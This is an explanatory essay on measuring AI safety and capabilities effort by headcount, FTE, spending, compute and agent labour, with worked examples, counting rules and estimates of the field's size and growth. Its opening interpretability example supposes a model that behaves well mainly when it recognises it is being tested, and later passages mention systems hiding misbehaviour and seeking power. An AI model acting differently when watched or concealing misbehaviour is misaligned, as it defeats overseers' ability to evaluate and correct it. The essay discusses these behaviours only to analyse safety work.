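# Measuring safety and capabilities effort in AI development by people, money, compute and automated agents

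## What an input measure is and what it is used to show

Companies that develop artificial intelligence do both safety work and capabilities work. Safety work is research and engineering meant to find, prevent or reduce harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge before release or training it to refuse certain requests. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to help the systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. A common worry is that capabilities work is advancing faster than safety work, so that developers will end up with systems they do not know how to make safe. The safety of AI cannot be measured directly, so people who want to check whether this worry is justified usually start with the inputs to each kind of work, which are researchers, money, chips and, since about 2025, AI systems that do some of the research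 themselves.

Any such count is an input measure. It covers what people put into research, as opposed to what comes out of it.

### From input to outcome

Suppose an AI company gives ten researchers a year to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces its answers. The researchers, their salaries and the computers they use are the inputs. By the end of the year they have a method that detects, from a model's internal activity, whether the model recognises that it is being tested. That method is the output. Before the company launches a new model, the team runs the method on it and finds that the model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test. Engineers then retrain the model, which makes it less likely to do harm after release. This lower risk is the outcome.

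The vocabulary comes from people who evaluate public programmes, especially foreign aid. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets many of the world's statistical standards, uses a longer chain in *Managing for sustainable development results*. Inputs are the financial, human and material resources, and activities turn them into outputs, meaning products, capital goods and services. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the higher-level effects that follow. For AI research, the three links of inputs, outputs and outcomes are enough, because the activities are the research itself and impacts can be counted as outcomes.

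The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) says that inputs should include the resources of every organisation involved, not only those of the one that funds or runs the project. The ten researchers probably relied on engineers who kept the model running for their experiments, and perhaps on two students lent by a university group. If so, a count of ten people understates the input.

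The OECD holds that organisations fully control their inputs, activities and outputs, but only partly control their outcomes. In research, organisations don't fully control their outputs either. A company can decide to hire ten interpretability researchers, but it can't decide that they will find a method. The OECD is surely right about outcomes, and working definitions it circulated in 2000 give some reasons: outside factors, how well people carry out a policy, and how good the policy was to begin with. In the example, the method might work on a small model and fail on the large one. The release team might be too rushed to run it. Managers might see the warning and launch anyway. The count of ten researchers would be the same in each case, though the outcomes would differ. The OECD glossary cautions that an indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation, even when someone has measured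 it accurately.

### The safety share

People rarely quote the input to safety work on its own. They set it against something larger:

$$\text{safety share} = \frac{\text{safety input}}{\text{stated total of the same input}}$$

If 20 of a company's 200 research staff do safety work, the safety share of its research staff is 10%. If the company has 1,000 employees in total, the same 20 people are 2% of its workforce. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative without its denominator, the total number of staff counted.

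The numerator and denominator in the formula need the same unit and the same period. Ten people who each spend half their time on safety count as ten heads but as five full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. Dividing ten heads by a total in FTE will overstate the safety share. Researchers have published estimates of the safety share for staff, papers, money and computing, which are four different quantities. For example, a company could well have a tenth of its researchers on safety and give them a fiftieth of its chips.

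### Size, share and growth

People use such counts to show how large the safety effort is, what share of the total it makes up, and whether it is growing faster or slower than capabilities effort. The answers to these questions can move separately, but they usually move together, which makes the questions easy to confuse. For example, suppose an invented company has 20 research staff on safety, 80 on capabilities and 100 on other things, such as fitting models into products. Here are three ways its next year might go.

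| | Safety | Capabilities | Other | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 20 | 80 | 100 | 200 | 10% |
| After a boom | 30 | 160 | 200 | 390 | 7.7% |
| After a cutback | 15 | 45 | 40 | 100 | 15% |
| After a reshuffle | 30 | 160 | 60 | 250 | 12% |

After the boom, the company can truthfully announce that its safety team has grown by half, although the safety share has fallen from 10% to 7.7% because everything else doubled. After the cutback, it can also truthfully say that the safety share has risen to 15%, although it has a quarter fewer safety staff.

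The reshuffle is the awkward case. Safety staff are up by half and the safety share is up too, so a reader who looked only at size and share would conclude that safety was gaining ground. But capabilities staff doubled in the same year. The share rose because the total grew by only a quarter, as the number of people who did neither kind of work fell from 100 to 60. Where the denominator contains nothing except safety and capabilities work, this cannot happen: the share then rises exactly when safety input grows by the larger percentage. Once the denominator holds anything else, the comparison with capabilities needs its own calculation, and the simplest tool is the ratio of one to the other. If safety input grows at a yearly rate $g_S$ and capabilities input at $g_C$, then after $t$ years

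$$\frac{S_t}{C_t} = \frac{S_0}{C_0}\left(\frac{1+g_S}{1+g_C}\right)^{t}$$

where $S$ and $C$ are the two inputs. Modest differences in growth add up. Say safety staff double every three years and capabilities staff every two. Six years on, the company's 20 safety researchers have become 80 and its 80 capabilities researchers have become 640. The safety team has quadrupled, which sounds splendid, and the ratio has gone from one in four to one in eight.

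Growth rates can also mislead, because a small team needs few hires to grow by a large percentage. If a safety team of 20 adds ten people while a capabilities team of 80 adds twenty, the safety team grows by 50% and the capabilities team by only 25%. The safety team is growing faster, but the gap between the teams has widened from 60 people to 70.

Which question matters most depends on whether one believes the amount of safety work needed grows with capabilities. Some safety work may stay fixed, such as a given set of tests before each release, which takes the same number of people however many others the developer employs. The absolute size of the safety effort matters most for that work. Other safety work probably grows, since somebody has to check each new thing a model can do, and the ratio or the share is a better guide there. Two people who agree on every number in the table can still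 disagree about whether 10% is enough because they hold different views of how much safety work grows with capabilities.

National statisticians have made the same distinction for decades. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for statistics on research and development (R&D), countries compare both their total R&D spending and its ratio to gross domestic product. A small country can have a high ratio and still spend less on research than one large firm. The OECD also originally intended the manual to help governments track changes in R&D resources over time and compare them with changes in other countries. These comparisons led to rankings, and governments later began to set themselves targets.

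### Why people count inputs at all

Counting researchers is a poor substitute for measuring the outcomes people care about. Inputs predict results so badly that each claim linking the two needs its own argument. There are still decent reasons to start with inputs.

Inputs can be measured before their effects are known. The first chapter of the OECD's *Frascati Manual* says that the standard concentrates on money and people because the outputs of R&D are hard to identify and measure, and depend on other inputs before they have any effect. Those effects may also take a long time to appear, and may occur in other places, among people who did none of the research. A safety researcher hired in January is on the payroll that month, but it may take years to learn whether the hire made a harmful failure less likely. If the failure never happens, it may be impossible to say who or what prevented it.

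Input measures also use ordinary units, so one can add up dollars or person-years across teams, companies and countries. There is no agreed way to add up outputs such as an interpretability method and a filter that blocks requests for weapons recipes, or to say which is bigger.

Managers and funders can also set inputs directly. A board can move five people to another team or reassign a tenth of the company's computing for a year, on a date it chooses, but it cannot decide that researchers will make a discovery. People who want a commitment that a company can keep therefore tend to ask for an input.

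Finally, someone else can check input measures, at least in principle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. It counts several input measures among the easier metrics to collect, because companies already hold most of the records. Personnel departments keep staff counts by role, and companies record R&D spending for their budgets and taxes. They probably also track computing closely, since they have to plan and pay for it. Most of the remaining work is sorting, such as tagging each computing job by the kind of research it belongs to.

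For now, inputs are auditable mainly in the sense that an auditor would know which records to ask for. Chan and colleagues point out that companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and that outsiders might find them hard to verify. They rate data on computing use as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much computing power a company has and how well the company uses it. Outsiders can estimate some headcounts from sources such as LinkedIn, and independent groups could corroborate more if companies gave them access.

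### When agents do part of the research

Counts of researchers have always rested on the unstated assumption that people do the research. More researchers therefore meant more research labour, allowing for differences in talent and hours. This assumption has begun to fail because AI systems now do some of the research.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It found that the leading companies were already using their own best models, often before public release, to help build better ones. One machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described using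 internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have made alone. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the claim that AI generates half of Google's new code. The workshop accounts are anecdotal, and the share of code that AI generates doesn't show how much of the research it does. But most workshop participants expected the use of AI in research to grow, and even modest growth would make a headcount a misleading measure of research effort.

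Return to the invented company in its starting year, with 20 people on safety and 80 on capabilities, and give both teams automated agents: AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with tools such as a code editor. Suppose the safety team's agents do as much as ten more researchers would, and the capabilities team's agents as much as eighty more. The labour is now 30 against 160, the same as after the boom, and the ratio has fallen from one in four to less than one in five. The staff list has not changed by a single name. (Putting agents' work into researcher-equivalents is a shaky business, and the numbers here are pure supposition.)

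Tracking whether headcount rises or falls does not correct for this either, because a flat headcount is compatible with both very little automation and a great deal of it. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shrink research staff if a few people with good tools can do what many did before. They also expect that human labour could become more valuable while some necessary part of the job, such as choosing the research direction, still needs a person, in which case companies might keep their staff or hire more. Toner and colleagues add that if AI systems took over quickly, companies could sideline employees well before the change showed up in hiring and firing.

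Money picks up some of what the staff list misses, because agents run on computers and computers cost money. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share of R&D spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

A company that spends \$40 million on research salaries and \$60 million on research computing has a capital share of 60%. If it then spends another \$100 million on running agents and hires nobody, the share rises to 80%. The share would also reach 80% if the \$100 million went on one large training run instead, and it would rise if chips became more expensive or the company wasted them, as the proposal acknowledges. The spending total should therefore be broken down by what the computing was for, and a count of people should be accompanied by a count of agents.

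Agents would complicate the comparison of safety with capabilities less if they helped both kinds of work equally. Chan and colleagues regard this as an open question and say there is little data on whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others. They suggest that safety may gain less because its progress is harder to measure, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour, and this could make the work harder to speed up. But agents might also take over routine coding, leaving people more time for oversight, or help to build better oversight tools. Companies could survey their own teams, which Chan and colleagues consider one of the most straightforward ways to compare the gains.

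## Deciding what counts as safety work and what total to compare it with

A company has to decide which teams are safety teams before it can compare them with its other teams. The first step in any count is therefore to write a rule that defines which work counts as safety work, whose work counts (employees only, or contractors and students too), the unit and period of measurement, and the total to compare the result with. Two people who apply the same rule to the same records should get the same number.

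AI safety has no clearly defined boundaries, and Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, call the field a "fuzzy catch-all". Anyone measuring it can do little better than they did, which was to use their own judgement about what to include and explain their choices so that readers could dispute them.

### Four counting rules

A hypothetical company has 3,000 full-time staff, of whom 1,000 are researchers. Among the researchers, 40 work in alignment teams, which try to get models to do what their developers intend, and 60 work in evaluations and security. Another 200 work in other teams and spend a tenth of their time on safety.

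The crudest rule goes by the organisation's label, counting everyone at a safety organisation and nobody anywhere else. It needs only a list of organisations and their staff numbers. It works tolerably for a small institute that does only safety research, although it also counts the bookkeeper. It fails for a company that does both safety and capabilities work, since the invented company would contribute either nobody or all 3,000 people, depending on how it describes itself. The OECD lets official statisticians take a similar shortcut by treating most projects at research institutes and research universities as R&D, but wants projects at businesses checked one by one.

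Counting by team requires a staff list that shows which team each person is on. Chan and colleagues recommend splitting the researcher headcount this way. The invented company has 40 safety staff if only the alignment teams count, and 100 if evaluations and security count as well. Both figures leave out the 200 people on other teams who do some safety work. Counting by team can also overstate safety work, because a safety team that spends weeks helping with a product launch still counts in full. Team names also differ between companies, and a company can raise its safety share by renaming a team.

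Counting projects requires a list of projects, a record of who worked on each, and someone to judge what each was for. Outsiders rarely have such a list, so they may use publications instead. Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80 that met the inclusion criteria. The count depends a good deal on how purpose is judged. Delaney found no paper specifically about making interactions between AI systems safe, but a looser criterion would have included papers on such interactions in general, which DeepMind in particular had published.

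Inside a company, a project count misses work that has no project, such as an hour spent reading a colleague's release plan. Suppose the invented company's list shows that 20 of the 60 people in evaluations and security look after office networks, and that the 200 part-timers spend half of their safety time on listed projects. The count is then 40 + 40 + 10, or 90 full-time equivalents.

The most detailed rule counts the fraction of each person's time spent on safety. It gives 40 + 60 + 20 = 120 full-time equivalents and is the only one of the four that counts all the work of the 200, but it needs records that most researchers do not keep. Chan and colleagues propose software in which an AI system sorts the activity on a researcher's screen, though they expect privacy objections and note that it would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. Their suggested categories are activities,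 such as debugging code or running experiments, that can be part of either a safety project or a capabilities project, so a safety count would need a second tag for the purpose of the work.

The alternative is to ask people how much of their time they spend on safety, but errors in their guesses can change the total a lot. If 200 people all guess one percentage point too high or all guess one point too low, the total is off by two full-time equivalents. The company has 110 full-time equivalents on safety if these people spend an average of 5% of their time on it and 140 if they spend 20%. The difference of 30 is three-quarters the size of the alignment teams.

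### How official statistics count research staff

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* contains statisticians' long-standing conventions for counting people who do research for part of the week. The OECD defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, and it classifies people by the tasks they do rather than by job title, doctorate or length of service. A technician who does a researcher's work on a project therefore counts as a researcher for that project. Managers who plan the scientific side of the work count as researchers too.

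R&D personnel is a wider group that also includes technicians and the support staff who serve research directly. It includes an accountant who manages one research team's budget, but not the general accounts department. Contractors count if they are fully integrated into the organisation's own projects, and are preferably reported on a separate line. R&D spending still includes the wages of cleaners and the accounts department, so even in official figures, a share of staff and a share of money don't cover the same people.

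For people who do several things, the OECD works out the FTE from hours:

$$\text{FTE} = \frac{\text{hours actually spent on R\&D in the period}}{\text{hours conventionally worked in the period}}$$

A full-time employee who spends 40% of their time on research for six months of the year counts as 0.2 FTE. A part-time employee on a 40% contract who spends 60% of those hours on research for the same period counts as 0.12 FTE. No one can count as more than one FTE, even if they work overtime. The same method can measure safety work, with safety hours as the numerator.

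The OECD also wants statisticians to collect headcounts, because each way of counting heads is misleading by itself. Counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it. In the invented company, these headcounts are 100 and 300, compared with 120 FTE. The company could truthfully report that 30% of its researchers work on safety.

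The OECD also recommends checking anyone who spends less than 0.1 FTE on research, about 20 working days a year, and excludes people below that threshold from both totals. The invented company's 200 part-timers are exactly at the threshold. If they actually spent 9% of their time on safety, applying the rule strictly would exclude them all, and the count would fall from 118 FTE to 100. The threshold is sensible for national statistics, where thousands of people with tiny contributions would inflate the headcount. In a safety count, such small contributions may make up a sixth of the total, so it is better to include them and show them on a separate line.

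### Cases on which counts split

Even with good time records, someone has to decide which hours count as safety work. Counts tend to differ over the same seven kinds of work. Answering two questions is enough to classify most of them, at least for counting purposes.

One question is whether the company would have done the work anyway, to make a better product or simply to run a business. The OECD's R&D manual covers a similar case, the first of a new line of icebreakers, which its builders use both for experiments and for breaking ice. The manual counts only the additional cost of the experimental part as R&D. The other question is whether the work is new or routine. The manual excludes routine tests from R&D, even when researchers carry them out, along with routine compliance with regulations. A safety count should record routine work on a separate line, here called safety operations, since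 rerunning an old test before a release may well prevent harm.

| Work | Safety research | Safety operations | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | New methods for reducing harmful behaviour | Collecting ratings of answers to harmful requests | Feedback meant to make answers more useful or pleasant |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Designing new tests | Rerunning existing tests before a release | General benchmarks of ability |
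| Information security | New ways to protect models from theft or tampering | Standard protection of models | Laptops, offices and payroll |
| Content moderation | New ways to detect misuse | Reviewing flagged conversations and accounts | Billing disputes and ordinary customer support |
| Fairness and bias | New ways to find or reduce unfair treatment by a model | Repeating known checks | The company's own hiring practices |
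| Policy staff | None, in a count of technical research | Writing and applying the company's own release rules | Lobbying and press work |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Studies that explain a new kind of failure | Routine watching for misuse and failures | Tracking speed and outages |

Human feedback is the hardest row to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Toner and Acharya count reward learning, the wider family of methods by which a system learns what its objective should be, as one of their three areas of safety research. Using their definition could bring in much of the work that makes a chatbot worth paying for, but excluding human feedback would miss the people who use it to stop a model from giving dangerous advice. The additional-cost rule divides the work between safety and capabilities, but anyone applying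 it will have to estimate the split roughly.

The way clinical trials are classified offers a model for classifying monitoring. By convention, the OECD counts the three trial phases before a drug's approval as R&D, but counts trials after approval only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. There is also a precedent for security work, since developing original encryption and security techniques counts as R&D but using standard ones does not.

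The research column excludes policy staff because Toner and Acharya use "AI safety" to mean technical research, not legal, political or social research. Readers who count governance research as safety research can add it back, as long as the total also includes policy researchers. Fairness belongs in the table because a model that treats people unfairly is behaving harmfully. Readers who want to count only catastrophic risks can subtract fairness if the company publishes each row separately.

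### Choosing the total

The whole workforce is the easiest denominator to find, but it is a poor guide to research priorities. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would lower the invented company's 120 FTE from 4% of staff to 3%. The OECD has a standard ratio of this kind, which divides the FTE of employed R&D personnel by the number of persons employed. Part-time staff lower this ratio because the denominator counts each of them as a whole person.

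The number of research staff is a better total for judging how a company divides its research effort, but it is hard to agree on who counts. Chan and colleagues would leave out people who build products on top of existing AI systems, as well as business, operations, marketing and legal staff. If the invented company counted 500 product engineers as researchers, its safety share would drop from 12% to 8%.

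The numerator and denominator must also follow the same rule. Suppose 20 of the 60 people in evaluations and security only rerun old tests. Their work is safety operations, not research, so a research share excludes them from both the numerator and the denominator. The share becomes 100 of 980, or 10.2%.

With those 20 back in, these are the company's results under each rule:

| Counting rule | Safety input | Share of 3,000 staff | Share of 1,000 researchers |
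|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation label | 0 or everyone | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Team, alignment only | 40 | 1.3% | 4% |
| Team, with evaluations and security | 100 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Project | 90 | 3% | 9% |
| Fraction of time | 120 | 4% | 12% |

Leaving the label aside, the safety share runs from 1.3% to 12%, a factor of nine, because the numerator can triple from 40 to 120 and the denominator can shrink by a factor of three. A critic could quote the low figure and the company the high one, and both would be accurate. The full definition of the high figure is "time that researchers spent on alignment, evaluations and security during the year, in FTE and including part-time contributions from other teams, divided by all researchers in FTE". Readers need this definition to compare the 12% with another company's figure.

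Adding up the figures for the frontier companies, those that develop the most capable models, shows how the leading developers as a group divide their effort. Suppose a second company has 4,000 researchers and 80 FTE on safety, a share of 2%. Together the two have 200 FTE among 5,000 researchers, or 4%, while the plain average of their shares is 7%. The 4% is right for the group, but it doesn't show that one company's share is six times the other's. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define their categories differently, which could make aggregate figures misleading.

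The widest total is everyone in machine learning. If that were 200,000 people, the same 200 FTE would be 0.1%. Most of the drop from 4% comes from adding people who may never work on a frontier model, such as those who forecast crop yields or plan delivery routes. The safety count would also have to include safety researchers at universities and non-profit institutes. A share of the whole field can be useful to a funder who wants to know where trained people go, but it is a poor measure of whether the companies building the most capable systems put enough of their own researchers on safety.

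## Counting people

No one has a staff list for the whole field of AI safety. Anyone estimating its size has to build one from websites, professional profiles and guesswork, and will miss organisations they have never heard of. A public count from 2025 arrived at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, now gives this figure. The compiler of the count published the whole list, so readers can see where the figure came from and judge how reliable it is.

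### How the 2025 count works

The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that do safety work, and recorded the year each began. The compiler then estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and its research. These estimates did not follow a formula, and the compiler calls them intuitive guesses.

The technical list has 70 groups, three of which had stopped this work by 2025. The other 67 had a total of 604 FTE (620 in another version of the list). A second list covers policy, governance and advocacy, and adds 500 FTE at 49 organisations.

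To estimate growth, the compiler added up the staff of all the organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals:

$$N_t = N_0(1+g)^t$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of FTE after $t$ years and $g$ is the yearly growth rate. The best fit for technical FTE gives a $g$ of 21%, which means the number doubles about every three and a half years. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, at 24%. The compiler puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year, but that figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a linear fit. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth keeps falling.

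The entries for the big AI companies are small, with 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The total of 90 is about 15% of the technical total, while the British government's AI Security Institute alone has 50. The company figures are outside estimates based on a strict version of the team rule, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. This leaves out part-time contributors on other teams and many of the engineers who build known safety methods into products, a job that frontier companies separate from inventing the methods. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and the compiler accepted that the company figures might be too low.

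Readers found other errors. Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and the compiler agreed that this was a mistake. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, was listed with 10 FTE, but a member of the centre estimated 18. The non-technical list gave 25 to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose staff work on a broad mix of ethics, governance and the humanities. A researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list.

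Mistakes like these partly cancel out, but omissions are a bigger worry. The same member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves safety groups, and that many academics work on safety without using the word. The list also includes employees of safety organisations who do other work, but the member expected more people to be missing than wrongly included.

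### Growth and better coverage

An earlier count by the same compiler, in 2022, found about 300 FTE in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work. The 2025 count is twice as high for technical staff and five times as high for non-technical staff. Part of the increase comes from hiring and part from a more complete list.

The founding dates help to separate the two. The 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations. The 2025 list has about 40 that were founded in 2022 or earlier, so the 2022 list missed roughly half of the organisations it could have included. Its catch-all row of about 80 independent researchers, other academics and trainees probably covered some of the staff at the missing organisations.

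Another 30 organisations on the 2025 list, with about 240 FTE, began in 2023 or later, so the 2022 count could not have included them. If the older organisations have hired nobody since 2022 and that count overlooked some of their staff, the true 2022 figure was about 400, and the field grew by half in three years, or 14% a year. If the 2022 count of 300 was right, the field doubled, which is 26% a year. The true growth rate is probably between these, though people who left older safety organisations for new ones will have inflated both rates a little, since their old posts may not all be filled.

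Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, provides a rough independent check on the count of non-technical staff. In 2022 the compiler found 45 researchers there who had given themselves the label "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. The label may have become more fashionable, so this doesn't prove that the work grew sevenfold, but at least some of the fivefold rise in staff is probably real rather than a result of better coverage.

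The fitted rate of 21% has a different problem. The compiler had no staff numbers for past years, so the model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety FTE in 2025, so the model also counts 30 in 2010. The resulting total for 2015 is about 50, more than half of it from DeepMind. A commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

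Overstating the early years makes growth look slower. A field that goes from 50 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 grows by 28% a year, and one that starts from 30 grows by 35%. The 2022 count assumed more gradual hiring, with each organisation starting with almost no one and adding staff steadily, and it produced a growth rate of 28%. The drop from 28% to 21% between the two counts is therefore not evidence that the field has slowed. But a list compiled in 2025 will also tend to omit organisations that closed years ago, and three closures in fifteen years seems very few for such a young field. Adding the missing organisations would raise the early totals and lower the growth rate.

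The changed assumption also weakens another criticism. One commenter noticed that revisions to past years always go up. For 2016, the 2022 count had fewer than 50 technical researchers, while the 2025 count has more than 100. If this is because the compiler keeps discovering people who had been working for years, the latest figure will also turn out too low. The commenter estimates that it would need to rise by 50 to 100%, from 600 technical FTE to between 900 and 1,200. But much of the upward revision for 2016 comes from assuming that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the start. The missing organisations are better evidence of an undercount. They don't show how large it is, but doubling the 600 is a sensible way to test whether an undercount would change a conclusion.

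### Estimates with other boundaries

Before anyone compiled lists of people in the field, estimates put the number working full-time on technical safety at about 50 in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021 and between 100 and 200 in 2022. These were probably guesses by people who knew most of the field personally.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number of people working on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022 at 300. The original range around this figure, published in the careers profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, was 100 to 1,500. In a comment under that profile, its writer explained that the figure counted only people who worked on safety directly. It excluded the hours spent writing the profile and people still training for a career in safety. The writer was unsure whether to count a safety organisation's operations staff.

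A 2023 revision raised the estimate to 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research, and added a separate guess of 800 people in complementary roles. Including the complementary roles would triple the total to 1,200. That is more than the 2025 count, so comparing the two figures would make the field appear to have shrunk.

In the September 2026 version of its guide, 80,000 Hours says the 1,100 figure is probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. This slightly overstates how narrow the list is, since it has entries for Meta and several university groups, but the criticism is broadly right. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. According to the profile on power-seeking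 systems, not all of these people work on the risk that AI systems will seek power for themselves.

The larger figure comes without a list or a method, so readers can't check it entry by entry. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment, where systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He bases this on knowing the organisations. He says 80,000 Hours has also commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions. The wider estimate covers other risks as well as misalignment, so it should be the larger of the two if both are right. But "thousands" covers anything from 2,000 to 9,000, and the two statements are too vague to conflict.

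Joining estimates that define the field differently can exaggerate its growth. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, an increase of 3,000%. The 2025 count lists more than 100 technical researchers in 2016 and about 600 in 2025, at most a sixfold rise. For 2017, the few dozen is probably closer to the truth than the back-projected hundred. But the thousand includes hundreds of people in policy and advocacy, and it is unclear whether the few dozen included people doing that work in 2017.

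To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people working in it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how many people the problem needs, which varies enormously between problems. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out universal gravitation more or less by himself.

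### The 2026 census

MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, is expected to publish a newer count later in 2026. In the spring it paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and determine or estimate its headcount and yearly spending. The contractor has already published personal observations, *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026), which contain no totals but describe several problems that any such count will run into.

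The same person can appear on several staff lists and be counted more than once. The contractor who compiled the census found one person listed in senior positions at four organisations, and learned that he had funded many safety organisations and often took a leadership or advisory role in those he backed. Counting full-time equivalents (FTE) would solve this if the organisations published hours, but team pages only show names and titles. Contractors are undercounted because they rarely appear on team pages. The census compiler, for example, is not in any organisation's count.

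When an organisation works on several problems, whoever is counting has to judge how much of its staff to include. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, covers biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI. The contractor found estimates that 10% to 25% of its funding and effort goes to people who work on AI risk. It has ten staff, so it would add between 1 and 2.5 FTE to the count. The error from one such organisation is tiny, but the contractor expects these organisations to become far more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern.

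Some organisations turn out to be abandoned websites, while others do real work without employees. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together existing Chinese institutions to represent the country abroad and advise its government. According to the notes, it has no staff and almost no budget, but it appears in the 2025 list with 10 FTE. Both could be right if the 10 FTE is the time of experts paid by the member institutions, but then those hours should be subtracted from the institutions' own totals.

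The companies vary even more. The contractor, working almost entirely from public information, concluded that xAI and DeepSeek have practically no safety teams. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, has an estimated 50 employees and has published very little beyond a 217-word manifesto. Under the organisation-label rule, all 50 would count as safety staff because of the company's name, and that is more than the 2025 list gives Anthropic. In a project count, there would be nothing to classify. The best option for an outsider is probably to leave the company out and include a note.

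### What share of researchers work on safety

The number of capabilities researchers is even less certain than the number of safety researchers. One 2022 estimate put it at more than 100,000 worldwide. The person who compiled the safety counts thought the real number was far lower, and would count only researchers who advance the state of the art. Both definitions are reasonable, so the table includes a broad and a narrow denominator.

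For the narrow measure, the 2025 list gives a combined 85 safety FTE for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their total number of researchers has to be assumed. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so if a third of them did research, it had 1,000 researchers. The table uses 4,000 for the three companies combined, to allow for the other two and for the possibility that more than a third of employees do research.

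| Safety input | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 604 technical FTE, all organisations | 100,000 capabilities researchers plus the 604 | 0.6% |
| The same, doubled for an undercount | 100,000 capabilities researchers plus the 1,208 | 1.2% |
| 85 FTE at three companies | 4,000 researchers (assumed) | 2.1% |
| The same, doubled for an undercount | 4,000 researchers (assumed) | 4.3% |
| 15 FTE at OpenAI | 3,000 employees of all kinds | 0.5% |

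The broad share is useful mainly as an order of magnitude, because its denominator is three years older than its numerator. If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 35% a year over those three years, the share would be about 0.25% rather than 0.6%. The narrow share is a better guide to the three companies' priorities, but it depends on their total number of researchers, which only they know. The 85 would be just over 4% of a total of 2,000, but about 1% of 8,000.

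Most of the 604 technical FTE work at institutes and universities, so dividing 604 by the 4,000 company researchers gives a ratio between two groups (15%), not a share.

A figure of around 2% for the leading companies is therefore defensible as a working assumption if it is given with a range of about 1 to 4%. Even a modest change in what counts as safety work could move the share outside that range. If the 3,915 other researchers spent an average of 5% of their time on safety, counting that time would add 196 FTE and bring the share to 7%.

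### When capabilities staff grow faster

A commenter on the 2025 count compared its 21% growth rate with a rough rate of 30 to 40% a year for capabilities, based on company headcounts and machine learning papers. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, or 78% a year over four years. Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, which is at least 32% a year over the same period. The yearly number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years, or growing by about 41% a year. None of these figures is a count of capabilities researchers, because the headcounts include sales staff and lawyers and the paper count includes every application of machine learning.

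With the middle of the range, 35%, a safety share of 2% would fall to about 1.2% in five years:

$$2\% \times \left(\frac{1.21}{1.35}\right)^5 \approx 1.2\%$$

The formula uses the capabilities growth rate for total staff, which is close enough when safety staff are such a small part of the total. Over those five years, safety staff would grow by a factor of 2.6 and capabilities staff by a factor of 4.5.

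The result depends heavily on both rates. The next table shows the share after five years, starting from 2% in each case. The safety growth rates of 28% and 35% come from assuming that the field had 50 or 30 people in 2015, respectively.

| Safety growth per year | Capabilities at 30% | Capabilities at 35% | Capabilities at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 28% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
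| 35% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

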